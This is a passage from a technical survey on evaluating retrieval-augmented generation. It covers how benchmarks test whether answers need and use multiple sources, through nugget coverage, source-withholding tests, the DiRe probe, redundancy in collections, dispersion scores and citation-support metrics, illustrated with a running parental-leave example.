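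CRUX also picks out a small set of passages that together answer all the sub-questions. It ranks the relevant passages by how many sub-questions they answer and adds them to the set until further passages add nothing new. For the 50 DUC requests, 274 passages are enough, or between five and six per request. The other 1,657 relevant passages are partly or wholly redundant.

This lets testers create a controlled condition by giving a generator passages known to cover every sub-question. Ju and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the result with those from other conditions. The table shows the percentage of sub-questions that the final text answered.

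| What the generator received | DUC | Multi-News |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 26.7 | 21.4 |
| Passages from the best ordinary retrieval method | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| The small set that answers everything | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| (The human summary itself, for reference) | 95.3 | 94.1 |

The small model left out more than a third of the information it was given, and a stronger one would probably leave out less. The first row shows a possible problem with the questions, because the model could answer about a quarter of them from memory.

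Ju and colleagues' term "required" is misleading for the small set, because the procedure stops when the set is sufficient and does not check whether a different passage could replace one of its members. In one of their examples, the requested report is about a school graduation where the valedictorian ended his speech with a surprise dance routine. Three passages together answer eight sub-questions, and none answers all eight. But the passages read like consecutive parts of one news story, and if they are, a system would need only one document.

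The ratings also contain errors. People checked 226 of them and found that the model had recognised only about 40% of the cases where a passage answered the sub-question. In the graduation example, it gave the human summary a zero on three sub-questions that the summary does answer. These errors make information look scarcer than it is, because a fact that appears in several passages may get credit in only one.

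The 50 DUC requests are still in use. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026), a paper on choosing passages for long answers, tests its method on them.

### Abstract questions over a collection

*ASTRA-QA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also relies on text that people have already written, but it uses reviews, tags and surveys as well as summaries. Its 869 questions are "abstract", meaning that the answer must combine material from a long document or several documents. The collection has about 2,100 academic papers and news articles.

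For questions about a single paper, GPT-4o extracted the main topics from peer reviewers' comments. For comparisons, it searched survey papers for passages that contrast two or more methods. Questions about change over time came from dated news stories. In each case the model wrote a question and a list of short topics that the answer should cover, 17 on average. One question asks how two families of methods for repairing computer programs differ, and its topics include "Copy Mechanism" and "Limited PL Knowledge" (PL stands for programming language). Topics this short are vaguer than nuggets, and an answer might mention one without explaining it.

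To refine each question, the team then retrieved ten related documents from outside the intended evidence and had a model judge whether the question depended on anything beyond that evidence. They also took candidate topics from five similar questions. A model added the ones that belonged and listed plausible but unsupported ones separately, so that graders could catch answers that included them. Finally, people removed low-quality questions.

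The results cover 11 retrieval configurations, all with the small Qwen3-8B as the generator. Scores are F1 on the topics, out of 100. "Plain retrieval" is an ordinary vector search that returns ten passages.

| Question type | Questions | Source documents | Plain retrieval | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of one document | 422 | 422 | 14.8 | 66.9 |
| Comparison of two things | 99 | 54 | 63.7 | 66.9 |
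| Comparison of three or more | 42 | 57 | 52.3 | 68.6 |
| List on a theme | 150 | 64 | 56.3 | 68.1 |
| Events and change over time | 156 | 1,579 | 23.8 | 33.5 |

Nearly half of the questions concern a single document, and these were the hardest for plain retrieval, probably because the documents are long. The papers average about 23,000 tokens, and ten passages of 512 tokens hold less than a quarter of that. On two-way comparisons, plain retrieval came within a few points of the best method, as one would expect if a survey had already made the comparison and the system only had to find the right few paragraphs. The 99 comparison questions were drawn from only 54 documents, which also fits this explanation.

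The questions about time most clearly need many sources, with about ten articles for each question, and no method did well on them. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the larger number of documents and to most of the methods having no way to select evidence by date.

They also ran each question with narrow, medium and wide search spaces, keeping the reference answer the same. Most methods got worse as the space grew. HiRAG scored 68.9 when it searched only the documents behind the question, and 35.7 when it searched all the documents for that question type. HippoRAG had the best overall score, 56.6, but 38.7% of its answers contained at least one topic from the unsupported list.

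### Many aspects and many sources

A question about the length, pay, eligibility rules and notice period of Alder's parental leave has four aspects, but Alder's policy covers them all. A question about the length of leave at Alder, Birch and Cedar has one aspect but needs three documents. The number of aspects therefore doesn't determine the number of sources, and the methods described so far mostly control the number of aspects.

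TREC's relevance scale illustrates the difference. The assessors for the 2025 track graded passages by how many sub-narratives they address:

| Grade | What the passage contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing related to the narrative |
| 1 | Related but general material |
| 2 | An answer to one sub-narrative |
| 3 | Answers to two or three |
| 4 | Answers to four or more |

For the sport narrative, a passage about sport as a mirror of society's values got a 2. Another passage got a 4 for covering four aspects: sport's effect on society, its popularity, pay and business. Some of that passage only announces what its author will discuss later, although the automatic graders are prompted to ignore mere mentions. Three passages like this could cover all nine sub-narratives, and the best possible passage would cover all nine alone. Rewarding broad coverage makes sense for a search engine, because a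 user would rather read one good page than nine. But the more passages with a grade of 4 a collection has, the fewer sources a complete answer needs.

Labels such as "cross-document" do not guarantee that a question's evidence is spread evenly across documents. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long professional documents, classes 165 questions as cross-document. It counts every document in which a question is grounded, even one that only supplies a definition, so the pages with the evidence may be concentrated in a few of them.

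A stricter definition starts from the facts. Let *H(n)* be the set of documents that state nugget *n*. Then a document *d* is required exactly when some needed nugget appears in *d* and nowhere else:

$$d \text{ is required} \iff H(n)=\{d\} \text{ for some needed nugget } n$$

A conclusion drawn from several facts, such as which firm pays the most, requires every document that any of those facts requires. In the leave example, each policy is the only source for its own firm's terms, so all three are required. If a magazine table also listed all three firms' terms, every fact would have a second source, and no single document would be required.

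A fact in the news usually appears in many articles. To find out which articles in the RAGTIME collection contain which nuggets, Samuel and colleagues had a language model check 22,344 documents that systems had retrieved or cited. Of its 686,576 judgements, 38,108 were positive. Across 34 requests, that is several dozen documents for an average fact. A system could miss most of those documents and still write a complete report. The rule that each request must have ten useful documents doesn't prevent this, since all ten might report the same discovery.

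### Making each source necessary

A summary question requires every source only if each one contains at least one needed fact that appears in no other document. Designers can ensure this in a few ways, all of which make the test less like ordinary searching.

One approach is to choose only facts that appear once in a real collection. In news, these are likely to be minor details that an assessor would have trouble calling vital, because other outlets repeat anything important. Lawrie and colleagues instead accepted requests with many relevant documents, which are probably closer to what people ask about.

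It is also hard to confirm that a fact appears only once. The TREC collection has about 113 million passages, so graders check only those that some system has found, often with a language model. On the RAGTIME articles, the model found 72% of the links between documents and nuggets that could be inferred from human judgements. If it misses links at random at that rate, a fact held by two documents will appear to have a single source about 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28). The true figure is probably lower, because when Samuel and colleagues inspected 60 of the apparent misses, only 17 were real. That would put the model's success rate near 90% and the chance of a false "single source" near 18%, which would still produce many bad questions in a test meant to require every source.

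Another way is to delete the duplicates. This makes the facts unique, but it also removes the many near-copies that a retriever would encounter in real search results.

The remaining option is to invent the facts, as Sun and colleagues did for their fictional technology company. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for business research reports, has a language model generate facts about a company. The model also writes distractors, which are details an analyst might plausibly ask about but that don't help with the research question. The designers therefore know exactly which facts a good report should contain. The drawback is that these facts were written to fit a question, unlike those in a real company's files.

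Requiring each fact to appear in only one document makes a test less realistic for some collections than for others. In a folder of company policies, inspection reports or patient records, each document is often the only source for its own facts, so designers have to change little. Most of the summary and report sets come from news and the open web, where designers have to create this property artificially.

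The sets are still good at detecting missing content. On an earlier TREC collection of foreign-language news, Samuel and colleagues re-sorted a retriever's results with a second model. The standard relevance score barely changed, from 0.819 to 0.821, but the share of nuggets in the top 20 documents fell from 0.836 to 0.786. A test without a list of nuggets would have missed this drop.

A high score is harder to interpret. A report that covers 14 of 16 nuggets may have drawn on ten articles or on one long article that contains most of the story, with the same score either way.

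## Checking that a question really needs every source

When an answer uses only one source, either the system ignored the others or the question didn't require them. Before grading any system, designers can check which sources a question requires by withholding some from a strong language model and seeing whether it still answers correctly.

### Withholding sources

In the basic test, the tester first checks that the model answers correctly when it has every required source. If it doesn't, its later failures can't be attributed to a missing source. The tester then withholds one source at a time, and if the model still answers correctly, the question did not need that source. Finally, the tester withholds all the sources to see what the model can answer from its training or by guessing.

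In the leave example, the test would confirm that "which firm pays the most" requires one source and the total number of weeks requires three. For a question with a long answer, the tester can count nuggets instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong. Withholding Birch's policy should remove three of the seven nuggets from the answer.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran all the steps of the basic test while building a set of 1,897 questions on 711 PDF documents. A model first had to answer each question from the collected evidence alone. The team then dropped the questions that a model could answer with no document. Finally, they hid each piece of evidence (a paragraph, table or image) in turn, and labelled it "crucial" if a strong model failed without it.

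A question stayed in the set if at least one piece of its evidence was crucial, which is a low bar for a question that should need several. The set has 2,969 crucial pieces, or about 1.6 per question, while the average question has 2.57 pieces of evidence. So on average about one piece per question could be removed without changing the answer. Of the 910 questions posed over several documents, 487 have their evidence in only one of them.

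Average accuracy is a cruder measure than checking each question. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) reports that removing one required page cut accuracy from 39.2% to 18.5% if the retriever had ranked that page lowest, and to 15.9% if it had ranked it highest. The missing page clearly mattered, but the averages don't show why the model still answered some questions correctly. The page may have been unnecessary, another page may have contained the same information, or the model may have already known the fact.

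One attempt per condition is also too few when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a model has to say which of two people is older, and each test withholds one of the birth dates. If the model guesses independently each time, it will answer wrongly in both tests only a quarter of the time, even though the question needs both dates. Repeating each test gives a success rate that the tester can compare with chance.

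Withholding sources one at a time can fail to show that two sources substitute for each other. *CUE-R* (2026) describes a test on 51 HotpotQA questions with a small model, Qwen-3 8B. Removing one supporting passage lowered F1 by about 0.2 on average, and removing both lowered it by 0.493. For seven of the questions, removing either passage alone did no harm, but removing both broke the answer. The paper calls these passages complementary, but for a question designer they look more like substitutes, because the model needed only one of them.

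The pattern of failures is therefore more informative than any single failure. The table below extends the classification of questions in *Jevidence* (2026), a paper on finding the evidence behind a model's decisions.

| What breaks the answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Withholding any one of the listed sources | The question needs each of them |
| Withholding some of them but not others | The others are superfluous |
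| Withholding all of them, but no single one | They repeat each other, or the model can fill one gap but not several |
| Withholding all of them and other documents too | The collection holds copies of the facts |
| Nothing, even with no documents at all | The model knows the answer or can guess it |

### Questions that need no documents

Benchmarks differ in how strictly they filter out questions that models can answer without the documents. *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, put 1,604 questions to three models without the files and told them to abstain if they weren't confident. It removed only the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a French tax-law benchmark, gave eleven models four attempts at each question without documents and dropped a question if any of the 44 attempts included the right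 value.

The tax-law rule is probably better for comparison questions. A yes-or-no question would almost never survive 44 attempts, so the rule removes guessable questions as well as memorised ones. The *RECON* rule, by contrast, keeps a question that only one of the three models can answer from memory.

After either filter, the models used for filtering will score very low without documents, because the designers kept the questions those models failed. *RECON* makes this point about its own no-document scores. A model that took no part in the filtering would give a fairer baseline.

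The filter also goes out of date. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) found that models had memorised a surprising range of old financial statistics, and removed the questions that leading models could answer from memory. By the time the paper was written, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer some of the 246 remaining questions without documents.

A model can also have memorized the facts in one source but not the others. It would then fail the no-document test but still do well when only that source is removed, so the source would look unnecessary. Invented documents avoid this problem.

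### Reading one paragraph at a time

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace et al., 2019) showed that many questions written to need two sources needed only one. It used HotpotQA, which gives a model ten paragraphs per question: the two the question was written from and eight distractors. The paper's model, built from BERT, an early language model, read each paragraph separately and returned the answer from the one that looked most promising. It could not combine paragraphs, yet its F1 was 67.1, when the best systems scored just under 70.

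People also did almost as well with a relevant paragraph missing. On 200 "bridge" questions, where one paragraph identifies something that another describes, graduate students scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 without one of the two relevant ones.

The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak. For example, one question asked for the former name of the animal that a nature reserve protects, and only one of the ten paragraphs was about an animal. Of the rest, 26 contained more clues than a reader needed, 8 had their whole answer in one sentence, and 4 had faulty answers.

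Comparison questions were a better test of whether a system uses both paragraphs. Under the study's rules, 45% of them needed both, including "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?" The one-paragraph model scored 54.5 on these, which is close to chance. It scored 70.5 on the 17% that were answerable from one paragraph, such as a question asking which of two writers was from England.

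Harder distractors helped much less once the model had trained on similar ones. When Min and colleagues chose distractor paragraphs that fooled their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining on such paragraphs raised it to 60.1.

### The DiRe probe

A model built so that it can't combine paragraphs shows that a shortcut exists, but not how much ordinary models gain from it. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test for *disconnected reasoning* that can be used on any model. Disconnected reasoning means reaching the right output without using one supporting fact to find or interpret another.

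One of their examples asks which country became independent when the Cold War started. A good reader learns from one fact that the Cold War started in 1947 and uses that year to identify India in another. A model could instead look for the only fact that gives a date of independence and, separately, for the only fact that mentions the Cold War. It would name India and list both supporting facts correctly without matching the years.

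To detect this, a tester takes the set of supporting facts *F* within the full context *C* and splits it into two non-empty parts, *F*₁ and *F*₂. The model *M* runs once without *F*₂ and once without *F*₁, so it never sees all the supporting facts together. The tester then merges the two outputs by a rule too simple to connect anything. For the answer, the rule takes whichever of the two the model was more confident in. For the list of supporting facts, it takes everything on either list. The model counts as using disconnected reasoning if the merged output is correct for at least one split:

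$$\exists\,\{F_1,F_2\}:\quad \text{merge}\big(M(C\setminus F_2),\;M(C\setminus F_1)\big)=\text{correct output}$$

For *n* facts there are $2^{n-1}-1$ splits, which means one split for two facts, three for three and seven for four.

For answers, this is close to running the withholding test on every way of splitting the sources. For the question about which firm pays most, one split puts Birch's leave policy on one side and Alder's and Cedar's on the other. The model answers "Alder" from the Alder and Cedar policies, and the question fails the probe if the model is more confident in that answer than in the one it gives from Birch's policy alone. A question that asks for the total passes, because only all three policies together add up to 48 weeks.

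Trivedi and colleagues gave each question the lower of its ordinary score and its probe score, and treated the average as the part of the model's performance that disconnected reasoning could explain. XLNet, a strong language model of the time, had an F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 points remained after they subtracted this part. A much simpler neural network had about the same remainder, so most of XLNet's apparent progress over it was not progress at connecting facts.

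The researchers ran the probe on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. Its probe score was almost the same as its ordinary test score, as expected if the probe measures what they intended. Guo, Gong and Lai (2022), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, later ran the probe on four models that scored between 71.7 and 76.2 on the ordinary test. Their probe scores were about two-thirds as high, between 44.5 and 50.3.

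The figure of 17.5 is an estimate because a model may behave differently with half the facts than with all of them, and may connect facts whenever it can. Trivedi and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe is unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts, since it can combine that fact with the ones it is given.

Guessing also inflates the probe score, and the effect grows with the number of sources. If a yes-or-no question has three supporting facts, the model has three chances to guess right. If the guesses were independent, at least one would be right 7 times out of 8 $(1-(1/2)^3)$. A model's guesses on nearly the same text are unlikely to be independent, so the true effect is probably smaller.

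As a remedy, the same team proposed adding versions of each question's context with a supporting fact removed, and giving credit only if the model recognised which versions were insufficient. This lowered the score that XLNet, trained to exploit disconnected reasoning, could reach that way from 59.8 to 40.7. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built 25,000 questions by chaining simple ones so that each step depends on the answer to another. A model limited to one step scored 30 F1 points lower on these than on earlier sets.

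### CRUMQs and MultiHop-RAG

The DiRe probe returned in a 2025 comparison of question sets written for RAG. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries*, generated questions that they call CRUMQs and compared them with MultiHop-RAG, whose questions GPT-4 wrote by linking claims from different news articles. The pipeline has five steps:

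1. A language model reads the information requests that accompany a collection and extracts topics from them. It makes the topics more specific with the help of relevant documents.
2. For each topic, the pipeline gathers up to 200 recent articles from Google News, PubMed and preprint servers. These are likely to be missing from both the collection and the models' training data.
3. The pipeline cuts the articles and the collection's own relevant documents into passages, and groups them in sets of two to six with at least one outside passage in each. A model writes up to ten questions from each group.
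4. A search of the collection returns ten passages for each question, and an LLM judge confirms that they don't answer it.
5. A model writes out the reasoning behind each answer with all the documents available, and the pipeline discards the question if the number of steps between sources (its hop count) is not the intended one. An LLM judge then rates four things from 0 to 2: whether the context is necessary, whether it is sufficient, whether the answer is correct, and whether it is the only correct answer. The judge repeats the two ratings of the context with only the original collection available. A question must score at least 1 on all six ratings.

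The result was 3,048 questions on two collections, one of them from the 2025 TREC RAG track. In step 5, necessity is a judge's opinion, and a middling rating is enough, so the removal test had to come afterwards. Liu and colleagues gave four models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, all the documents for each question and then ran the DiRe probe. They defined the cheatability of a question set as

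$$\text{cheatability}=\frac{\text{F1 on the probe}}{\text{F1 with all the documents}}$$

It reached 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG but never exceeded 23.6% on CRUMQs. The best answer score with all the documents was 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG and 31.9 on CRUMQs.

The MultiHop-RAG finding is the more reliable of the two because its ratio has a score of 84.4 in the denominator, which keeps it stable. A value near 100% means that at least one model lost almost nothing when it never saw all the evidence together. The ratio is a share of the models' score, not of the questions, so it does not support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that disconnected reasoning can answer up to 96.7% of the questions. Models may also have answered some questions from memory, since the news articles date from before the set's release in 2024 and newer models may have seen them in training. Yes-or-no questions with several supporting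 facts also give the probe extra chances to guess correctly. These explanations do not make MultiHop-RAG a better test of whether a system uses every source, because a system could benefit from the same memory and luck.

The low figure for CRUMQs needs more care because a few lucky answers could change a weak model's ratio a lot. Two extra points on the probe raise the ratio by 2.4 percentage points for a score of 84.4, by 6.3 for a score of 31.9, and by 20 for a score of 10.

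Hard or badly written questions alone don't explain the low ratio. If the models had failed at random under both conditions, the two scores would have been about equal and the ratio close to 100%. A model that scores 31.9 with all the documents and has a ratio of 23.6% would get about 7.5 on the probe, so having all the documents together seems to help. But this evidence covers only the third of the marks that the best model earned. For the rest, either the models could not connect the facts or there was a fault in the question, its reference answer or the word matching used to compare the model's answer with the reference. The ratio can't be used to tell which.

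CRUMQs are also designed to be unanswerable from their collections. This doesn't affect the ratio, since the models had the outside articles for that test. In normal use, though, the right response is to point out that something is missing, so CRUMQs test whether a system notices an absent source. Testing whether a system uses all the sources it could have found requires questions that the collection can answer.

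With access to only the original collections, systems built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 12% to 19% of the supposedly unanswerable questions correctly. In those cases, the models either remembered the facts or found them in a passage that the ten-passage search in step 4 had missed.

### Copies elsewhere in the collection

A question can pass all these tests and still not need its listed sources if other documents in the collection repeat the facts. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured how often facts are repeated. It split passages into single facts, found possible copies by comparing vectors with a deliberately loose threshold, and had a language model confirm that two statements were equivalent. The table shows the share of facts that also appear in another passage, and how often GPT-5 Mini answered questions about each collection correctly without retrieving anything.

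| Collection | Facts with a copy | Correct without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Annual reports of six technology firms | 63.2% | 42.3% |
| US patents | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| US federal law | 25.1% | 26.1% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 73.7% |

None of the four collections is ideal for questions that need every source. Few facts in Wikipedia are repeated, but the model can already recall most of them from memory. It can recall much less of the patents, but half of their facts are repeated. The federal code comes closest, with a quarter of its facts repeated and a quarter of the questions answerable from memory.

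These figures overstate the problem if the sources being counted are documents, because a copy can be in another passage of the same document. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for copies within single long documents and found them for 14 of 26 questions about financial reports. If a company's report gives its profit in both a table and a summary, a system can use either passage but still needs the report.

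Cho and Lee require that answering each question takes all of the facts chosen for it and no others. An LLM judge enforces this rule and four others. Eight researchers checked a sample of the judge's decisions and found that 12 of the 120 questions it had passed were faulty, while 59 of the 120 it had rejected were sound. Rejecting sound questions is less of a problem for designers than keeping faulty ones, but one faulty question in ten is a lot for a small test.

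One response to copies is to list alternatives. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, label a set of evidence pages for each step of a question, and count the evidence as found if the retriever returns at least one page from every set. When more than five pages answer a single-step question, a model rewrites it with a distinguishing detail until five or fewer do. If *H(n)* is again the set of documents that state nugget *n*, the number of sources that a question really needs is the size of the smallest set of documents *S* that covers every nugget:

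$$\text{sources needed}=\min\{|S| : S\cap H(n)\neq\varnothing\ \text{for every needed } n\}$$

For the leave policies this is three, and it would drop to one if the collection also held the magazine table.

A tester can also look for copies by deleting the listed sources and having a model answer from the remaining search results. *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) describes a filter like this for video, which discards a question if Gemini 2.5 Flash can answer it using only clips other than the listed one. The same procedure would work for documents, though it would miss any copy the search doesn't find.

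### What removal leaves open

Yuan and colleagues distinguish three things that testers often confuse: whether the answer needs one specific location, whether it needs the fact itself, and which location the model read. Hiding one location tests only the first. To test the second, the tester must hide every copy of the fact.

In the researchers' experiments on questions whose facts appeared more than once, four models kept 76% to 94% of their correct answers when only the location listed in the benchmark was hidden, but only 20% to 53% when the researchers hid every copy they had found. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 correct answers per model, and the researchers had made sure that each input contained a copy.

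Removing documents cannot show which copy of a fact a model read. If two documents state Birch's pay, a model might use either, and the answer would still be available if one were removed. Similarly, a removal test can show that a question needs a source, but not that a given system used it. Showing that requires tests on the system's own answers.

Removal tests also change which questions stay in a benchmark. Yuan and colleagues compared a benchmark with the larger set its questions came from. The benchmark's designers had located the evidence by hiding page elements one at a time. They kept 78 of the 115 questions whose facts appeared once, but only 11 of the 30 whose facts had copies. This suits a designer who wants every source to be necessary, but it leaves out many questions of the kind that users of a repetitive collection will ask, where a system can skip a listed document and still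 give a complete answer.

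## Measuring which sources an answer used

A system's answer can use a source such as Birch's leave policy in several senses: it contains facts that the policy states, it cites the policy, or it would have been different without the policy. An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another, so researchers measure them separately. They also plant invented facts in known documents, so that they know in advance which document each fact could have come from.

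### Matching facts to documents

The most direct method is to compare the answer's text with the documents. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, used this comparison to define a text's *dispersion*, a measure of how many source documents are needed to account for its content. They applied it to news summaries, but it works the same way for any long answer.

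Their software splits the summary and its source documents into propositions, each a single statement. A model trained on matching text then decides which propositions express the same information. For a summary *S* and a set of source documents *D*, let *s(D\*, S)* be the number of propositions in the summary that match something in a subset *D\** of the documents. The coverage of that subset is

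$$\text{cov}(D^*)=\frac{s(D^*,S)}{s(D,S)}$$

The denominator counts only propositions that match at least one document, so a claim that the writer invented doesn't affect the result.

Next, the software picks the document that covers the most, adds the one that contributes the most new coverage, and continues until it has added all *n*. If cov*ₖ* is the coverage after *k* documents, the dispersion score is the area above the resulting curve:

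$$\text{AAC}=\frac{1}{n_{\max}}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(1-\text{cov}_k\right)$$

The constant *n*max puts different datasets on one scale. The score is zero when a single document covers everything, and it rises with the amount of content that still lacks a source at each step.

In the leave example, six of the seven nuggets each come from a single document, two from each policy. The table shows the share of these nuggets covered as documents are added, for the complete answer and for the partial answer that leaves out Birch.

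| Documents added | Complete answer (6 facts) | Partial answer (4 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

With *n*max set to 3, the complete answer scores (2/3 + 1/3 + 0)/3 = 0.33, and the partial answer scores (1/2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.17.

A tester can tell that the partial answer's 0.17 is low only by comparing it with the complete answer's 0.33. The score also depends on how evenly an answer draws on its sources. Suppose a third answer gives eight facts about Alder, one about Birch and one about Cedar. Its coverage would be 0.8, 0.9 and 1, for a score of 0.10, which is lower than the partial answer's even though it uses all three policies. The number of documents needed to reach full coverage is a better guide here, since it is three for this answer and two for the partial one.

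Wolhandler and colleagues found that some popular summarisation datasets barely needed more than one source. They began with nine MultiNews topics, each with four source articles, for which people had already matched the summary's propositions to the articles. One article covered 70% of the propositions, and two covered 95%. Their automatic scores, with *n*max at 10, ranged from 0.1 for WCEP-10, a set of very short news summaries, to 16.5 for the DUC summaries of 2006 and 2007. MultiNews scored 1.8. These scores must be the formula's value times 100, because a topic with 25 documents can't exceed 2.4 without scaling. On the same scale, the complete leave answer would score 10 and the partial one 5.

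The Multi-News score also matters for later benchmarks that reuse its data. The CRUX framework, for example, uses Multi-News summaries as ideal answers, so many of its requests can probably be answered almost entirely from one article.

Matching misses the sentences that best show a writer combining sources, a serious flaw that Wolhandler and colleagues noticed when they tried it on medical studies. A summary of several studies may conclude that their results conflict, but no single study states that, so the conclusion matches none of them. In the leave example, the seventh nugget, that Alder pays the most, also matches no document, so the formula ignores it.

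Matching also can't show which document a fact came from when several contain it. For *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (Ernst, Shapira and colleagues, 2024), trained annotators matched every proposition in 100 MultiNews summaries to passages in the source articles. Of the 1,332 propositions, 577 (43%) matched only one passage. The rest matched at least two, although some of these passages may be in the same article.

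In *Which Information Matters?*, Mascarell, L'Homme and El Helou (2024) tried to measure how summaries combine sources. They divided the information that sources contribute to a human-written summary into what every source provides (redundancy), what only one provides (unique), and what emerges only from reading the sources together (synergy). The seventh nugget is an example of synergy. To estimate the amount of each, they used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how much more probable a source sentence and a summary sentence are together than separately.

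Measured synergy was zero in all four datasets, but the method may be bad at detecting it. Mascarell and colleagues checked it on reading-comprehension questions that require several sentences to answer. Average synergy was 0.28 for correct answers, 0.26 for incorrect ones and 0.24 for question-answer pairs about a different passage, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Because the method barely separates correct inferences from unrelated text, the zero scores are poor evidence that people don't combine sources.

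Their finding on the order of sources is more useful. In all four datasets, the first three documents contributed the most unique information, however many documents there were. The reason is unclear. MultiNews's sources are the articles that its editors cited, and the editors may have cited their main source first. Testers should vary the order of the documents, because a source that seems underused may only have been late in the list.

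### Citations and support

Many RAG systems name their sources, so a tester can read off which documents an answer credits. The usual check is for support. TREC's judges give each pair of sentence and passage a score of 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support or 0 for none, and combine the scores in two ways:

$$\text{weighted precision}=\frac{\text{sum of support scores}}{\text{number of citations judged}}$$

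$$\text{weighted recall}=\frac{\text{sum of support scores}}{\text{number of sentences in the answer}}$$

Precision falls when an answer cites irrelevant passages, and recall falls when a sentence has no citation. For example, an answer might have three sentences, where the first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it and the third cites nothing. If partial support counts as 0.5, the answer's precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and its recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5.

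The judges look only at the first citation in each sentence, although the 2024 rules allowed up to 20. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that they couldn't afford to have people read them all and chose to judge more topics instead. The 2025 track also judged only the first citation, as Upadhyay and colleagues report.

This rule works badly for comparisons because it can mark down a sentence for drawing on two sources. The third sentence of the partial leave answer compares Alder with Cedar and cites both policies. A judge who sees only Alder's policy would probably rate that sentence as partially supported, so the answer would score 2.5/3 = 0.83 on both measures.

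*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for questions about images, avoids this problem. It computes recall by judging each sentence against all its cited documents together, and precision by judging each citation separately and averaging the results. The partial answer would then have a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.83. That recall is fairer to the third sentence, but neither method lowers the score for leaving out Birch. *Recall* here is the share of the answer's sentences that have support, not the share of needed facts that it states.

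Support scores are also noisy. Thakur and colleagues compared GPT-4o's grades with those of human judges on 6,742 sentence-passage pairs and found that they matched only 56% of the time. The human judges found no support in 2,338 pairs, while GPT-4o did so in 1,211. An independent judge re-assessed a sample of 537 pairs, including some from a second test condition, and agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, so the original judges may have made more of the mistakes.

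Even a perfect support score doesn't show that the model used the document because, as Yuan and colleagues point out, a citation can support a statement without being the source the model relied on. The model might have already known the fact and then looked for a passage that fits. *CUE-R* mentions a study by Wallat and colleagues in which up to 57% of citations failed a test of whether the model had relied on the cited document.

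A model can also rely on a document without citing it. Banerjee and colleagues measured how often models cite both relevant facts when there are two. They planted a sentence in a long book text, for example that a character called Stuart has been vegan for years, and asked which character can't eat brandade. Answering requires knowing that brandade contains fish. In the two-fact version, a second planted sentence supplies this knowledge. The models had to return the answer and the numbers of the lines it rested on. The table shows how often they cited each fact, in texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters.

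| Model | Cited the primary fact | Cited the secondary fact |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The low figures for GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 don't necessarily mean that they overlooked the second sentence, because a model that already knows what brandade contains can answer without it and may reasonably cite only the line about Stuart. The researchers also tested questions that require two facts, such as a company's founder and the founder's specialty. On the shortest texts, Sonnet 4.5 and the other leading models gave the right answer and cited both facts at least 98% of the time.

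A third test is better evidence of neglect. Banerjee and colleagues changed the second sentence to contradict common knowledge, so a model had to rely on the text to answer correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept most of their accuracy. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the Sonnet models did much worse, especially at giving both the right answer and the right lines, which is consistent with their having been relying on knowledge from training.

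Asking for citations can also change the answer. On the harder book texts, at lengths between 300,000 and 900,000 characters, the Sonnet and Gemini models' accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points higher when they had to cite lines. A tester who adds citations only to see which sources a system uses may therefore overestimate how well the system answers without them.

### Removing a source from the prompt

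Removing a document from the prompt tests whether the answer depends on it. This resembles the withholding test for questions, but it uses the documents the system retrieved and checks whether that system's own answer changes.

The simplest way to measure which sources an answer used is to change the sources, run the generator again and compare the two answers. *CUE-R* does this for questions with five retrieved passages by removing one passage, replacing it with another on the same topic that doesn't support the answer, or adding a second copy of it. Removing or replacing a passage made the answers less accurate. Adding a copy mostly left the answers unchanged but affected the model's stated confidence.

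*CUE-R* also has a combined measure of how much the model's behaviour changed, which averaged 0.61 to 0.63 on one question set after a passage was removed or replaced. Half the weight in that measure depends on which passages the model listed as used. The model can't list a passage that is no longer there, so some of the change is automatic.

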